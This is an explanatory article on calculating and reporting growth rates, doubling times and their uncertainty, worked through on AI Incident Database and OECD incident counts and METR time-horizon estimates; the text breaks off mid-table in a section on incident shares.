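# How to summarise growth in AI incident counts and capability benchmarks

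## What a level, a growth rate and a doubling time each say

Most claims about how fast artificial intelligence is changing rest on one of two kinds of data. The first is counts of reported harms. The AI Incident Database, for example, is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did, and it gives a total for each year. The second is the scores of successive AI models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses this second kind of data. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

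Incident counts can mislead because they depend on who is looking, and benchmark scores because they depend on which tasks the testers chose, but the arithmetic of growth is the same for both. Most of it comes from fields that were describing growing quantities long before AI researchers were, especially epidemiology and cancer research.

### Definitions and conversions

A level is the value of a series at one date, such as 150 incidents in a year or a horizon of two hours. Every other summary compares two levels. Here, N₁ is the earlier level, N₂ is the later one, and t is the number of years between them.

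- Absolute change = N₂ − N₁
- Percentage change = 100 × (N₂ − N₁) / N₁
- Logarithmic growth rate, g = ln(N₂ / N₁) / t
- Doubling time, T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g
- Factor a year = 2 to the power (365 / T), with T in days

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the constant, continuously compounded growth rate that would take the series from N₁ to N₂. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) uses the same conversion, with r for g, and gives an example from March 2020, when UK cases were doubling about every 3.5 days. The growth rate r was therefore 0.693 / 3.5, or about 0.2 a day.

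Now take an invented database that lists 100 incidents in its first year, then 150, 210, 280 and 360.

| Year | Incidents | Increase | Percentage change | g | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | | |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 50% | 0.405 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 210 | 60 | 40% | 0.336 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 280 | 70 | 33% | 0.288 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 360 | 80 | 29% | 0.251 | 2.76 |

The increase gets larger every year while the percentage gets smaller. "The largest yearly rise on record" and "growth has slowed again" are therefore both true of year 5, and a writer can choose whichever suits their argument. The increases would also grow if the percentage stayed constant. At 50% a year, the counts would be 100, 150, 225, 338 and 506, with increases of 50, 75, about 113 and about 169. From year 1 to year 5, the original invented series has a g of ln(3.6) / 4, or 0.320 a year, which is equivalent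 to a factor of 1.38 a year and a doubling time of 2.16 years.

One reason to use logarithms instead of percentages is that a percentage change depends on which number is the base. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* gives the standard example: if one number is 25% larger than another, the second is 20% smaller than the first. On the logarithmic scale the change is 0.223 in either direction, and only the sign differs. Logarithmic changes can also be added. A rise of 50% followed by one of 40% makes a total rise of 110%, not 90%, whereas the logarithmic changes, 0.405 and 0.336, add up to the logarithm of 2.1, apart from rounding.

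That second property is useful for reported harms. The number of reports is the number of events times the share of events that are reported, so the growth rate of reports is the growth rate of events plus the growth rate of that share. If the share rose by a fifth between years 1 and 2, then 0.182 of the 0.405 comes from better reporting, and events grew by 25%, not 50%. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* says of its own estimates that a lengthening doubling time means slower transmission only if the reporting rate has stayed the same.

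For slow growth, g and the percentage nearly coincide. For fast growth they part company.

| Doubling time | g (a year) | Factor a year | Percentage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 days | 0.35 | 1.41 | 41% |
| 365 days | 0.69 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 210 days | 1.20 | 3.34 | 234% |
| 120 days | 2.11 | 8.23 | 723% |
| 90 days | 2.81 | 16.6 | 1,563% |

Rounding starts to matter towards the bottom of this table. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, converts METR's old doubling time of seven months to a factor of about 3.3 a year, which is correct for seven months. METR's unrounded figure of 196 days gives a factor of 3.6.

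### The trouble with doubling times

A doubling time can be easier to reason with than a growth rate. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment in which 459 students at Swiss universities imagined a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some of them had to guess, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. The right answer was about a million. Among students told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. Among those told that cases doubled every 3 days, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000, still only about a quarter of the right answer. Students did better when asked how long the country would take to reach a million cases. The median answer was then the correct 30 days, whether they were given the growth rate or the doubling time.

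That is a decent argument for making the doubling time the number readers remember. But it is a bad number to calculate with, because g is in the denominator, so when g is near zero, small changes in g change the doubling time a lot.

Suppose the invented database records 365 incidents in year 6 and 350 in year 7. In year 6, g is 0.014 and the doubling time rises from under 3 years to 50. In year 7, g is −0.042 and the doubling time is −16.5 years, meaning that the count would halve in 16.5 years at that pace. Between these two cases, at zero growth, the doubling time is infinite. The doubling time changes this sharply even though the growth rate only goes from 0.25 to 0.01 to −0.04. The Royal Society made this point in August 2020, when new infections in the UK were stable or slowly declining and the doubling time had lost most of its use. *On COVID-19 Modelling* adds that a policy that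 doubles the doubling time halves the growth rate, so a government could do this any number of times without bringing growth down to zero.

Averaging doubling times can mislead. The five yearly doubling times for years 2 to 6 have a mean of 11.8 years, but the count rose from 100 to 365 over that period, which is a doubling every 2.7 years. Adding year 7, when the count fell and the doubling time was therefore negative, lowers the mean to 7.1 years, as if growth had sped up. The mean yearly growth rate, by contrast, correctly falls from 0.259 to 0.209.

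This happens with real data too. In *Quantitative analysis of tumor growth rate and changes in tumor marker level*, Mehrara, Forssell-Aronsson and colleagues (2009) reanalysed published blood levels of prostate-specific antigen, a marker for prostate cancer, from 12 patients before and after treatment. After treatment the marker rose more slowly in eight patients and slightly faster in two. In the other two it began to fall slowly, which gave them doubling times of minus 155 and minus 646 months. A standard significance test found a clear difference between the growth rates before and after treatment (p below 0.002), but not between the doubling times (p of 0.1). Averaging the columns of their table gives a mean growth rate that falls from about 25% to 10% a month, but a mean doubling time that goes from 4 months to minus 60, because the two patients with the best results have large negative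 doubling times.

Mehrara and colleagues also simulated two groups of 100 tumours, with mean growth rates of 1.02% and 1.38% a day. The mean doubling times were practically the same, at 66 and 63 days. They ran the simulation a few times and chose a run that showed the contradiction well, so the result proves that the two averages can disagree but doesn't indicate how often they do.

Converting a growth rate to a doubling time distorts the error range in the same way. *A quantitative compendium of COVID-19 epidemiology* (2020) quotes an early estimate of the epidemic's growth rate, 0.10 a day, with a close to symmetric 95% range of 0.050 to 0.16. The corresponding doubling time is 7.4 days with a range of 4.2 to 14, which extends 3.2 days below the estimate and 6.6 days above it. The longer side is always the one for slower growth, and its length increases without limit as the lower end of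 the growth rate approaches zero.

Shortening a doubling time T by 20% raises the growth rate by 25%, because the rate goes from ln 2 / T to ln 2 / (0.8T). When METR revised its test tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and it described progress as "20% more rapid". The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but the growth rate is 26% higher, and the annual growth factor rises from 4.6 to 6.9, an increase of about 50%.

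### Chance in a pair of counts

Some of the change between two yearly counts is luck. If incidents happen independently of one another at some underlying average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A count of 100 then has a standard error of about 10, or 10% of itself. More generally, the logarithm of a count a has a variance of roughly 1/a. For two independent counts the variances add, so the standard error of ln(b/a) is roughly

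√(1/a + 1/b).

McGill University's *BIOS601* lecture notes on comparing rates (2022) set up a likelihood for counts divided by an amount of exposure, and the same error formula follows from it. Dividing by the exposure does not change the formula as long as the exposure is known exactly.

For years 1 and 2 of the invented database, the formula gives a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/150), or 0.129. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so g lies between 0.15 and 0.66. This corresponds to growth of between 16% and 93%, and a doubling time of between 1.05 and 4.5 years. The range is wide for counts in the hundreds, and it assumes that every incident was recorded perfectly.

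The Poisson calculation also assumes that entries are independent, which is its main weakness. One faulty product can generate a dozen reports in a month, and one news story can send reporters looking for others like it. Suppose every event produced exactly four entries in the database, so that 100 entries represented 25 events. A count of 25 has a standard error of 5, so the 100 entries have a standard error of 20, double the Poisson figure, and their variance is four times their mean. *Sample size issues in time series regressions of counts on environmental exposures* gives the general rule: if the variance exceeds the Poisson value by a factor φ, the standard error grows by the square root of φ. With a φ of 4, the range for g in year 2 runs from −0.10 to 0.91. Because this includes zero growth, the doubling time can be anything from 0.76 years to infinity, and the negative part of the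 range corresponds to halving times of 6.9 years or longer.

Epidemiologists deal with this constantly. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* attributes the extra variance in disease counts to causes that include superspreading and incomplete reporting, and notes that φ can be quite large in practice. *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality* uses a model that allows more than one death per incident, because a single crash or fire can kill several people. The simple square-root formula is best treated as a minimum, since the true error is larger for clustered events. The formula applies only to counts, not to time horizons, which are estimated by a different procedure with its own errors.

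### Axes, and growth against acceleration

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 300. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400. A series with a constant growth rate is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and its slope is g. *Fitting to the UK COVID-19 outbreak, short-term forecasts* draws three such lines through daily hospital admissions in London, with slopes of 0.21 a day before lockdown, −0.06 during it and −0.02 after the partial relaxation of May 2020. The steeper first line shows that admissions rose much faster than they fell.

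Linear and logarithmic axes can both mislead. On a linear axis, all but the last few doublings of an exponential series lie flat along the bottom, so the series seems to have taken off just recently, no matter when the chart is drawn. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, and it gives small counts more space than their precision justifies. A rise from 2 incidents to 4 looks the same as a rise from 200 to 400, although the standard error of the log ratio is 0.87 for the first and 0.087 for the second.

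The curve for the first five years of the invented database bends upward on a linear axis and downward on a logarithmic one. The more useful convention is to say that a series grows when g is positive and accelerates when g is rising, which for a growing series means that the doubling time is getting shorter. By that standard the invented series has been decelerating since year 3. It does accelerate in the sense that each increase is 10 larger than the one before, but every exponential series accelerates in that sense, so the word adds nothing to "grows exponentially". The Royal Society recommends watching the rate of change of r as an early sign of the effect of loosening a lockdown, and describes it in passing as the second derivative of the incidence. Strictly, it is the second derivative of the logarithm of the incidence, and in the invented series the two have opposite signs.

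There is a standard model for this kind of growth, in which the total keeps rising but its relative growth rate falls. *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease* (2015) models a total C as growing at the rate r × C^p, where p lies between 0 and 1. Growth is linear when p is 0 and exponential when p is 1. For values in between, C grows roughly as t^m, where t is time in years, so the relative growth rate falls as m/t and the doubling time lengthens by ln 2 / m each year. The invented counts follow the square of time quite closely, so m is 2 and the doubling time should lengthen by about 0.35 years each year, as it does in the last column of the first table (1.71, 2.06, 2.41, 2.76).

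Acceleration is much harder to establish than growth because it is a difference between two growth rates, each with its own error. In the invented counts, the log ratio from year 1 to year 5 is 1.28 with a Poisson standard error of 0.11, so the growth is more than eleven standard errors from zero. Between the first step and the last, g falls from 0.405 to 0.251. That difference of 0.154 has a standard error of 0.152, so it is about one standard error from zero, before allowing for clustering.

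## The AI Incident Database's yearly counts

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022. The database is almost certainly growing faster, but it is harder to tell whether harms have grown at the same pace, because the counts depend on what the editors treat as one incident, how much time they spend looking for old ones, and when someone takes the total.

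### Who adds incidents, and what counts as one

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database, which opened in 2020. The database's examples of incidents are a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash, and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. Near harms also count. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly list by the database's lead editor (Atherton, 2026), includes a reportedly AI-generated sepsis alert that would have led to a dialysis patient getting possibly inappropriate fluids if a clinician hadn't stepped in.

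Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, which asks for submissions even from people who are unsure whether an event qualifies. Human editors then check each submission against a threshold of AI involvement, with some discretion. For example, the database generally excludes political satire made with AI, but Atherton included an apparently AI-altered arrest photo that the White House shared, because an official source was making it harder to tell real evidence from manipulated evidence.

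Atherton has contributed roughly half to two-thirds of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, although its rules allow public submissions and journalists often call it crowd-sourced. The database credits him with 902 new incidents, anonymous submitters with 156, and the next named contributor with 93. It held between 1,300 and 1,850 incidents during 2026. The yearly count would therefore rise if he had more time to spend on submissions.

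An incident is an event, and a report is a news article or other document about it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed the whole database, which then contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, almost five per incident. Growth in reports therefore partly measures how many outlets cover each incident. Stanford's yearly counts use incidents rather than reports.

After merging the reports, the editors must still decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Atherton lists a single incident for Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. The list for May to July 2026 has one incident for an automated moderation system that wrongly banned more than 8,000 Discord users, but two for delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. A single entry also covers the chatbot Grok's sexualised images of real women and children, which began spreading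 in late December 2025. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* in TIME magazine, quotes an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour.

A yearly count weights all of these equally, so it can grow while total harm shrinks, or the other way round, even if the editors miss no incidents.

### The rise from 233 to 362

Applying the conversions from the previous section to the two latest counts gives:

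| Summary | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Absolute change | 129 more incidents |
| Percentage change | 55% |
| Logarithmic growth rate, g | 0.441 a year |
| Factor a year | 1.55 |
| Doubling time | 1.57 years, or about 19 months |

The doubling time is an extrapolation here, since nothing doubled between 2024 and 2025.

If incidents were independent, the standard error of g would be √(1/233 + 1/362), or 0.084. The 95% range for g would then be 0.276 to 0.605, which means growth of 32% to 83%, or a doubling time of 14 to 30 months. Independence is a generous assumption, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

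The assumption is generous because entries arrive in clusters. In spring 2026 Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, looked more closely at the local press, and then worked backwards through earlier coverage. The list for May to July 2026 has 148 new incidents, at least 15 of them about Kosovo. Atherton warns readers against using such clusters to measure how often harms occur in a country.

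The effect of this cluster can be roughly estimated. Clustering multiplies the Poisson variance by a factor φ, which equals the mean, over all entries, of the size of the cluster each entry belongs to. If 15 entries form one cluster and the other 133 stand alone, φ is (15 × 15 + 133 × 1) / 148, or 2.4. The same batch also has groups of robotaxi incidents and older chatbot cases, so 2.4 is probably too low for that batch, although other batches may be less clustered. The table shows how different values of φ would affect the 2024–2025 comparison.

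| φ | 95% range for growth | 95% range for doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent incidents) | 32% to 83% | 14 to 30 months |
| 2.4 (one cluster like Kosovo) | 20% to 101% | 12 to 45 months |
| 4 | 12% to 116% | 11 to 75 months |

All three ranges exclude zero, so the count very likely rose by more than chance would explain. "About 55%" is a fair summary of the rise, but "doubling every 19 months" suggests more precision than two yearly totals can support.

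### The same year in different editions

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the 2024 count at 233, a rise of 56.4% over 2023. That percentage and the 55% for the following year compare different kinds of numbers, so their similarity does not show steady exponential growth.

A rise of 56.4% to 233 implies a count of 149 for 2023. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), gave 123 for 2023, up 32.3% on 2022, which implies 93 for 2022. The count for 2023 therefore grew by 26 incidents, or 21%, between the two editions, after the year had ended.

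| Edition | Earlier year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 93 (2022, implied) | 123 (2023) | 32.3% |
| 2025 | 149 (2023, implied) | 233 (2024) | 56.4% |
| 2026 | 233 (2024) | 362 (2025) | 55.4% |

Chaining the printed percentages gives the wrong count. Growth of 32.3% and then 56.4% would turn 93 incidents into 192, not 233. The difference comes from the revision of the 2023 count, which neither percentage includes.

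Incidents grew 56% from 2023 to 2024 using the revised count for 2023, or 89% using the count first printed, which gives a doubling time of 19 or 13 months. The 56% figure is probably too low, because the editors had an extra year to add incidents to the 2023 count. The 89% figure compares the first count for each year. It would be right if the editors had recorded the same share of each year's eventual total by the time Stanford counted, but too high if they had recorded a smaller share for 2023 than for 2024.

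Stanford HAI seems to have changed the basis of comparison in the 2026 edition without saying so. The edition's figure for 2024 is 233, the same number printed a year earlier, even though the database had since gained incidents from 2024. Atherton lists seven among the additions of November 2025 to January 2026 alone. Unless the database's editors removed or merged as many as they added, Stanford HAI carried the old figure over. In that case the 55% compares each year's count as first published, and the comparable figure for the year before is 89%, not 56%.

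On that basis growth slowed, with g falling by 0.198, from 0.639 to 0.441. The 2024 count is the end point of one growth rate and the starting point of the other, so its variance counts four times in the difference, which has a standard error of √(1/123 + 4/233 + 1/362), or 0.168. The apparent slowdown is 1.2 standard errors from zero before any allowance for clustering. It would be equally mistaken to report that incident growth has slowed sharply or that it has held steady at 55%.

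Stanford HAI explains in a footnote to the chart that the database keeps updating its counts, including those for past years, so the printed totals may not match the live ones. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the Stanford series, repeats the warning. Its predecessor, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), also carried the warning. That chart dated from April 2025 and was not due for an update until May 2026, so a reader in early 2026 saw totals almost a year old.

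### Why old years keep growing

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart of "Reporting Lag", defined as the time between an incident and the first published report about it. The chart leaves out the delay between that first report and the incident's addition to the database, which also affects yearly counts and can be much longer. For example, deepfake videos from the Delhi election of February 2020 were added almost six years later. If a newspaper covered them that same month, the chart would show a lag of a few weeks at most.

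The quarterly lists give a better idea of the full delay because they include each new entry's incident date. Atherton's list for November 2025 to January 2026 has 108 incidents, of which 107 are dated, and 45 of those (42%) happened before November. Of the first 122 entries in the list for May to July 2026, 119 are dated, and 78 of those (66%) happened before May. The higher share does not necessarily mean that news took longer to reach the editors, because Atherton was also going back through older coverage, as he had in the previous quarter, when he searched Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed.

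Some incident dates are approximate. A four-year catfishing campaign has a single date in July 2026, and an incident involving one victim of a deepfake investment scam is dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder. A yearly series has to assign each of these to a single year.

Late entries make measured growth too low when a fresh year is compared with an older one, because the editors have recorded a smaller share of the fresh year's eventual total. If they have recorded a share c₁ of the earlier year's total and c₂ of the later year's, the measured log growth rate is the true one plus ln(c₂ / c₁), which is negative when c₂ is smaller than c₁. The first count for 2023 was 123/149 of the count a year later, and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.192. A bias of that size would make true growth of 55% look like 28%.

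The bias can also make growth look too high. At least 37 of the incidents added between May and July 2026 happened in 2025. They were added after Stanford's 2026 edition came out in April, so unless the editors have removed others, the count for 2025 has risen from 362 to at least 399. Dividing this newer count by the printed 233 for 2024 would give growth of 71%. The extra 16 percentage points would come from allowing more time to add incidents to the 2025 count than to the 2024 count.

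There are two consistent ways to avoid this. One is to compare each year's count at the same point, say four months after the year ends. The other is to download the whole series on one day and leave out the latest year or two, which will receive most of the late entries. The first method gives an answer sooner, but only works if the editors' effort stays about the same. The second allows time for late entries, although a deliberate search such as the one in Kosovo can still add more incidents to one old year than to another.

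Neither method corrects for changes in what journalists cover. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI, and that the news covers only some incidents and only some of those reach the database.

### "50% year-over-year from 2022 to 2024"

Booth also writes that reports of AI-related incidents "rose 50% year-over-year from 2022 to 2024". This can mean that the count rose by 50% in each of two years, or that the 2024 count was 50% above the 2022 count.

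| Reading | Total factor, 2022–2024 | Growth a year | Doubling time | Implied 2022 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% each year | 2.25 | 50% | 21 months | 104 |
| 50% in total | 1.50 | 22% | 41 months | 155 |

The last column takes the 2024 count as 233. Stanford's 2024 edition implies 93 incidents for 2022, so a 2022 count of 104 would require 11 incidents to have been added later, and a count of 155 would require 62. The reading that gives 104 is much more plausible, but its 50% is best taken as an average, since counts of 104, 149 and 233 give yearly rises of 43% and 56%. "Rose by an average of about 50% a year between 2022 and 2024" would have removed the ambiguity.

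Using 93 for 2022 instead gives average growth of 58% a year, but this again mixes counts from different editions. A modest revision of the 2022 count would produce roughly the difference between 50% and 58%.

### Scaling up an unfinished year

In the same sentence, Booth reports that incidents in the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the total for all of 2024. The simplest full-year estimate multiplies by 12/10, so more than 233 incidents in ten months becomes more than 280 in twelve, or growth of at least 20%. Stanford later printed a count of 362, well above this minimum.

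The adjustment assumes that incidents are spread evenly over the year and that the editors have already recorded everything that happened up to October. The second assumption was false. Atherton's list shows that between November 2025 and January 2026 the editors added another 33 incidents dated January to October 2025. Multiplying by 12/10 accounts for the two missing months but not for incidents missing from the ten months already counted.

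A January 2026 project from an AI forecasting hackathon used a more careful version of this adjustment, scaling up the unfinished year according to the typical monthly pattern in earlier years. This accounts for differences between months, but it may not fully account for late entries. Earlier years have had longer to fill, so their monthly pattern doesn't show how incomplete the recent months of the unfinished year are.

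The project then fitted a Poisson regression, a model that multiplies the expected count by a constant factor each year. The project let that factor change once, around 2021, because the counts began rising faster around then, and gave recent years more weight. The forecast of the yearly total used only dates and past counts, not data on how many people use AI or how many editors are at work. A separate model split the total by type of harm. To get a range of outcomes, the project ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions and adjusted their spread to match the model's errors in predicting 2022, 2023 and 2024 from earlier data.

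The forecast was that yearly incidents would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. Over five years, that is growth of 43% to 62% a year, or a doubling time of 17 to 23 months. The count rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, and five years of growth at that rate would multiply it by 9, so the forecast roughly matches a continuation of recent growth.

The change of slope around 2021 could reflect a change in how incidents were collected as well as any change in AI. The database opened in 2020, so the editors had to collect earlier incidents in retrospect but could record later ones as the news came out. The Poisson model treats incidents as independent, which the Kosovo entries are not, although matching the spread to past errors should compensate for some of this.

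In its tests on 2022 to 2024, the model did not beat a simple baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The baseline assumed that the recent average would continue, which makes it a weak baseline for a series growing this quickly. A baseline that repeated the latest growth rate would have been a better test of whether the model's added complexity helps.

### Counts for 2026

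Applied to the 362 incidents in 2025, the forecast's growth rates imply between 518 and 585 incidents in 2026. The most recent numbers available for comparison are the database's incident IDs, which are assigned in order of entry.

| Period of entry | New IDs | IDs a month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
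| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | about 210 | 60 |

The first row comes from Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and the last from the highest ID, 1828, on the front page of the AI Incident Database in mid-November. The monthly pace of additions rose by almost 80% in about a year.

The IDs count incidents added to the database, whenever they happened, so they don't show that AI incidents are up 80%. Of the 119 dated entries from May to July 2026 examined above, 72 (about 60%) were for incidents that happened in 2026. One of the newest entries in November concerned a Taiwanese romance scam that began in 2022 and led to indictments in September 2026. A fair test of the forecast needs a count of incidents that happened in 2026, made about as long after the end of the year as Stanford's count of 362.

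## The OECD monitor and the MIT tracker: other counts of the same years

The AI Incident Database relies on a handful of people reading the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy, runs a similar monitor that relies mainly on software. In spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The monitor also held 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly have led to harm but hadn't.

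To measure growth accurately, the software has to pick up the same share of harms every year, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. A bigger catalogue therefore doesn't necessarily give a better growth rate.

### How the OECD monitor counts

The raw material comes from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the remaining steps:

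1. The software retrieves events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning or facial recognition.
2. A small language model throws out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An "incident" with three articles, two of them about hazards, becomes a hazard.
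4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

The software behind the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* runs daily on events that are one to four days old. The OECD warns that articles published after those four days are likely to end up as a separate event, despite the merging step. Stories about harm often run for months, through lawsuits, investigations and settlements, so an entry in the monitor is closer to a burst of news coverage than to a single harmful event. The monitor had grown to about 19,565 incidents and hazards by early December 2026. One entry from that month is about the pirated books that Anthropic used to train its Claude models, although the company had settled with the authors long before. One of the hazards from the same day is Elon Musk warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

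Mengesha and colleagues tested how much this matters for one type of harm, chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. They found 8 matches among the monitor's US entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Most were duplicates or general articles about the problem, and removing those left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Entries rose almost tenfold, while cases tripled. One and three are tiny numbers, but they suggest that the overcounting grew, from 8 entries per case to about 26. If it had stayed at 8, it would not have affected the growth rate.

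### One month, several summaries

Stanford HAI takes its monthly series from the OECD monitor, with hazards filtered out. The series peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month moving average was 326. If that average covers August to January, the six months total about 1,956 incidents, and the five months before January averaged about 304.

A year-on-year comparison for January 2026 needs the January 2025 count, but Stanford HAI's chart doesn't label it. The best substitute is an average for 2025. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, published during 2025, gives an average of about 330 incidents a month for the year to that point, though this figure may include hazards.

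| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January against the six-month average | 435 / 326 | 33% higher |
| January against the five months before it | 435 / 304 | 43% higher |
| January against the 2025 average | 435 / 330 | 32% higher |
| Six-month average against the 2025 average | 326 / 330 | 1% lower |

So a writer could accurately report either that incidents reached a monthly record, a third above the previous year's average, or that they had barely changed since the first part of 2025.

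Chance alone doesn't explain January's count of 435. The gap between it and the previous five months is 6.6 standard errors if incidents are independent, and still 3.3 if clustering quadruples the variance. A more likely explanation is the Grok image scandal, which began in late December. Within weeks, according to Booth, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, the UK's media regulator opened an investigation, and Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the image tool. The AI Incident Database has a single Grok entry, but the OECD monitor could have created a new incident for each development that came more than four days after the last. This is a guess, because Stanford HAI doesn't break down the 435 by story.

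The moving average is less affected by a month like this, but it describes a period centred two and a half months before the latest month. If incidents were growing steadily by 50% a year, it would sit about 8% below the current level. A spike also stays in the average for exactly six months. If every month after January went back to 304, the average would stay at 326 through June and drop to 304 in July, when January left the window, even though the monthly count had not changed.

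Year-on-year comparisons cancel out seasonal patterns because they compare the same month in each year, but they count a spike at full weight twice. A spike in January 2026 inflates growth for that month, then depresses growth for January 2027, when it becomes the base.

### The OECD series beside the AI Incident Database

Comparing growth over the same years requires an earlier value for the OECD series. Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, which relays a chart by the data company Statista, gives rounded monthly figures of about 50 in early 2020, over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. These figures are second-hand and crude. The last is well above Stanford HAI's 435 for the same month, probably because Statista used a different filter or a different copy of the data. Values from the same chart should at least be more comparable with each other than with Stanford's.

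The AI Incident Database's counts are yearly, so the nearest equivalent window is 2023 to 2025.

| Series | Start | End | g (a year) | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, counts as first printed | 123 | 362 | 0.540 | 72% | 15 months |
| AI Incident Database, revised 2023 count | 149 | 362 | 0.444 | 56% | 19 months |
| OECD monitor, single months | 200 | 500 | 0.458 | 58% | 18 months |
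| OECD monitor, January peak smoothed | 200 | 375 | 0.349 | 42% | 24 months |

The last row multiplies the 500 by the ratio of Stanford HAI's average to its peak (326 / 435) and dates the result to the end of October 2025, the middle of the six months.

Smoothing has an even larger effect on whether growth appears to accelerate. The rounded OECD figures quadrupled from early 2020 to early 2024, or 41% a year. After that, growth rose to 58% a year if the series ends with one unusual month, but stayed at about 42% if it ends with an average.

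The counts in both databases show what Stanford HAI calls "a consistent and sharp increase", but their agreement is weaker evidence about harms than it looks. Mengesha and colleagues think the databases draw on largely overlapping news sources, so both counts rise if journalists become more interested in AI harms.

The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, in the middle of the window. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the earlier system was a text classifier trained on 1,762 examples to find sentences describing an AI incident. Its definition covered potential harm and even "deviations from expected performance". In testing, 89% of the sentences it flagged described real incidents, and it caught 90% of the incidents. But 72% of the test sentences described incidents, compared with only a few percent of AI news events, so its false alarm rate on real news could have been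 quite different. This makes it hard to tell whether the switch raised or lowered the count. The OECD is reclassifying the older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, any growth rate that spans November 2024 partly compares counts made with two different methods.

Dividing incidents by all AI news partly corrects for changes in media interest. In *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a conference talk from January 2026, the monitor's developers found that incidents were rising but their share of AI-related events was stable. The OECD has since written that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". If incidents grow by 58% a year and their share falls, AI news must be growing by more than 58%. That is evidence against the idea that the press is increasingly fixated on AI harm. It doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because more stories about chip companies' stock prices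 would also lower the share of incidents without preventing any.

### Sorting the same incidents by type

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by risk type, cause and severity, based on the news reports attached to each one. Because it reuses those entries, it isn't a third independent count. Its developers hadn't yet fully validated the classifications when Booth described the tool in January 2026, so small differences between categories may not be reliable.

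Large differences are still informative. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. The share of incidents that people caused on purpose has risen every year since 2021. Booth reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved before 2023, but incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. This fits Atherton's (2026) finding that impersonation for profit, especially fake investment schemes, was the largest thread in the new entries from the winter of 2025–26.

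Booth also reports that malicious use has risen eightfold since 2022. If that means 2022 to 2025, it is three doublings in three years, or a doubling time of 12 months. The total went from roughly 93 to 362 over the same period, a doubling time of about 18 months. Neither rate applies to AI incidents in general. Reports of discrimination actually fell in 2025, as did reports of AI-generated misinformation. (The MIT tracker's own page describes false or misleading information as a growing share since 2022, but its interactive charts are labelled 2015–2024, so that comment may predate the 2025 data.)

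Shares can mislead as well. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. An example would be a self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist. It's tempting to conclude that such failures are becoming rarer. Here are the AI Incident Database's totals with invented shares of 30% and 25%:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
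|---|---|---|---|
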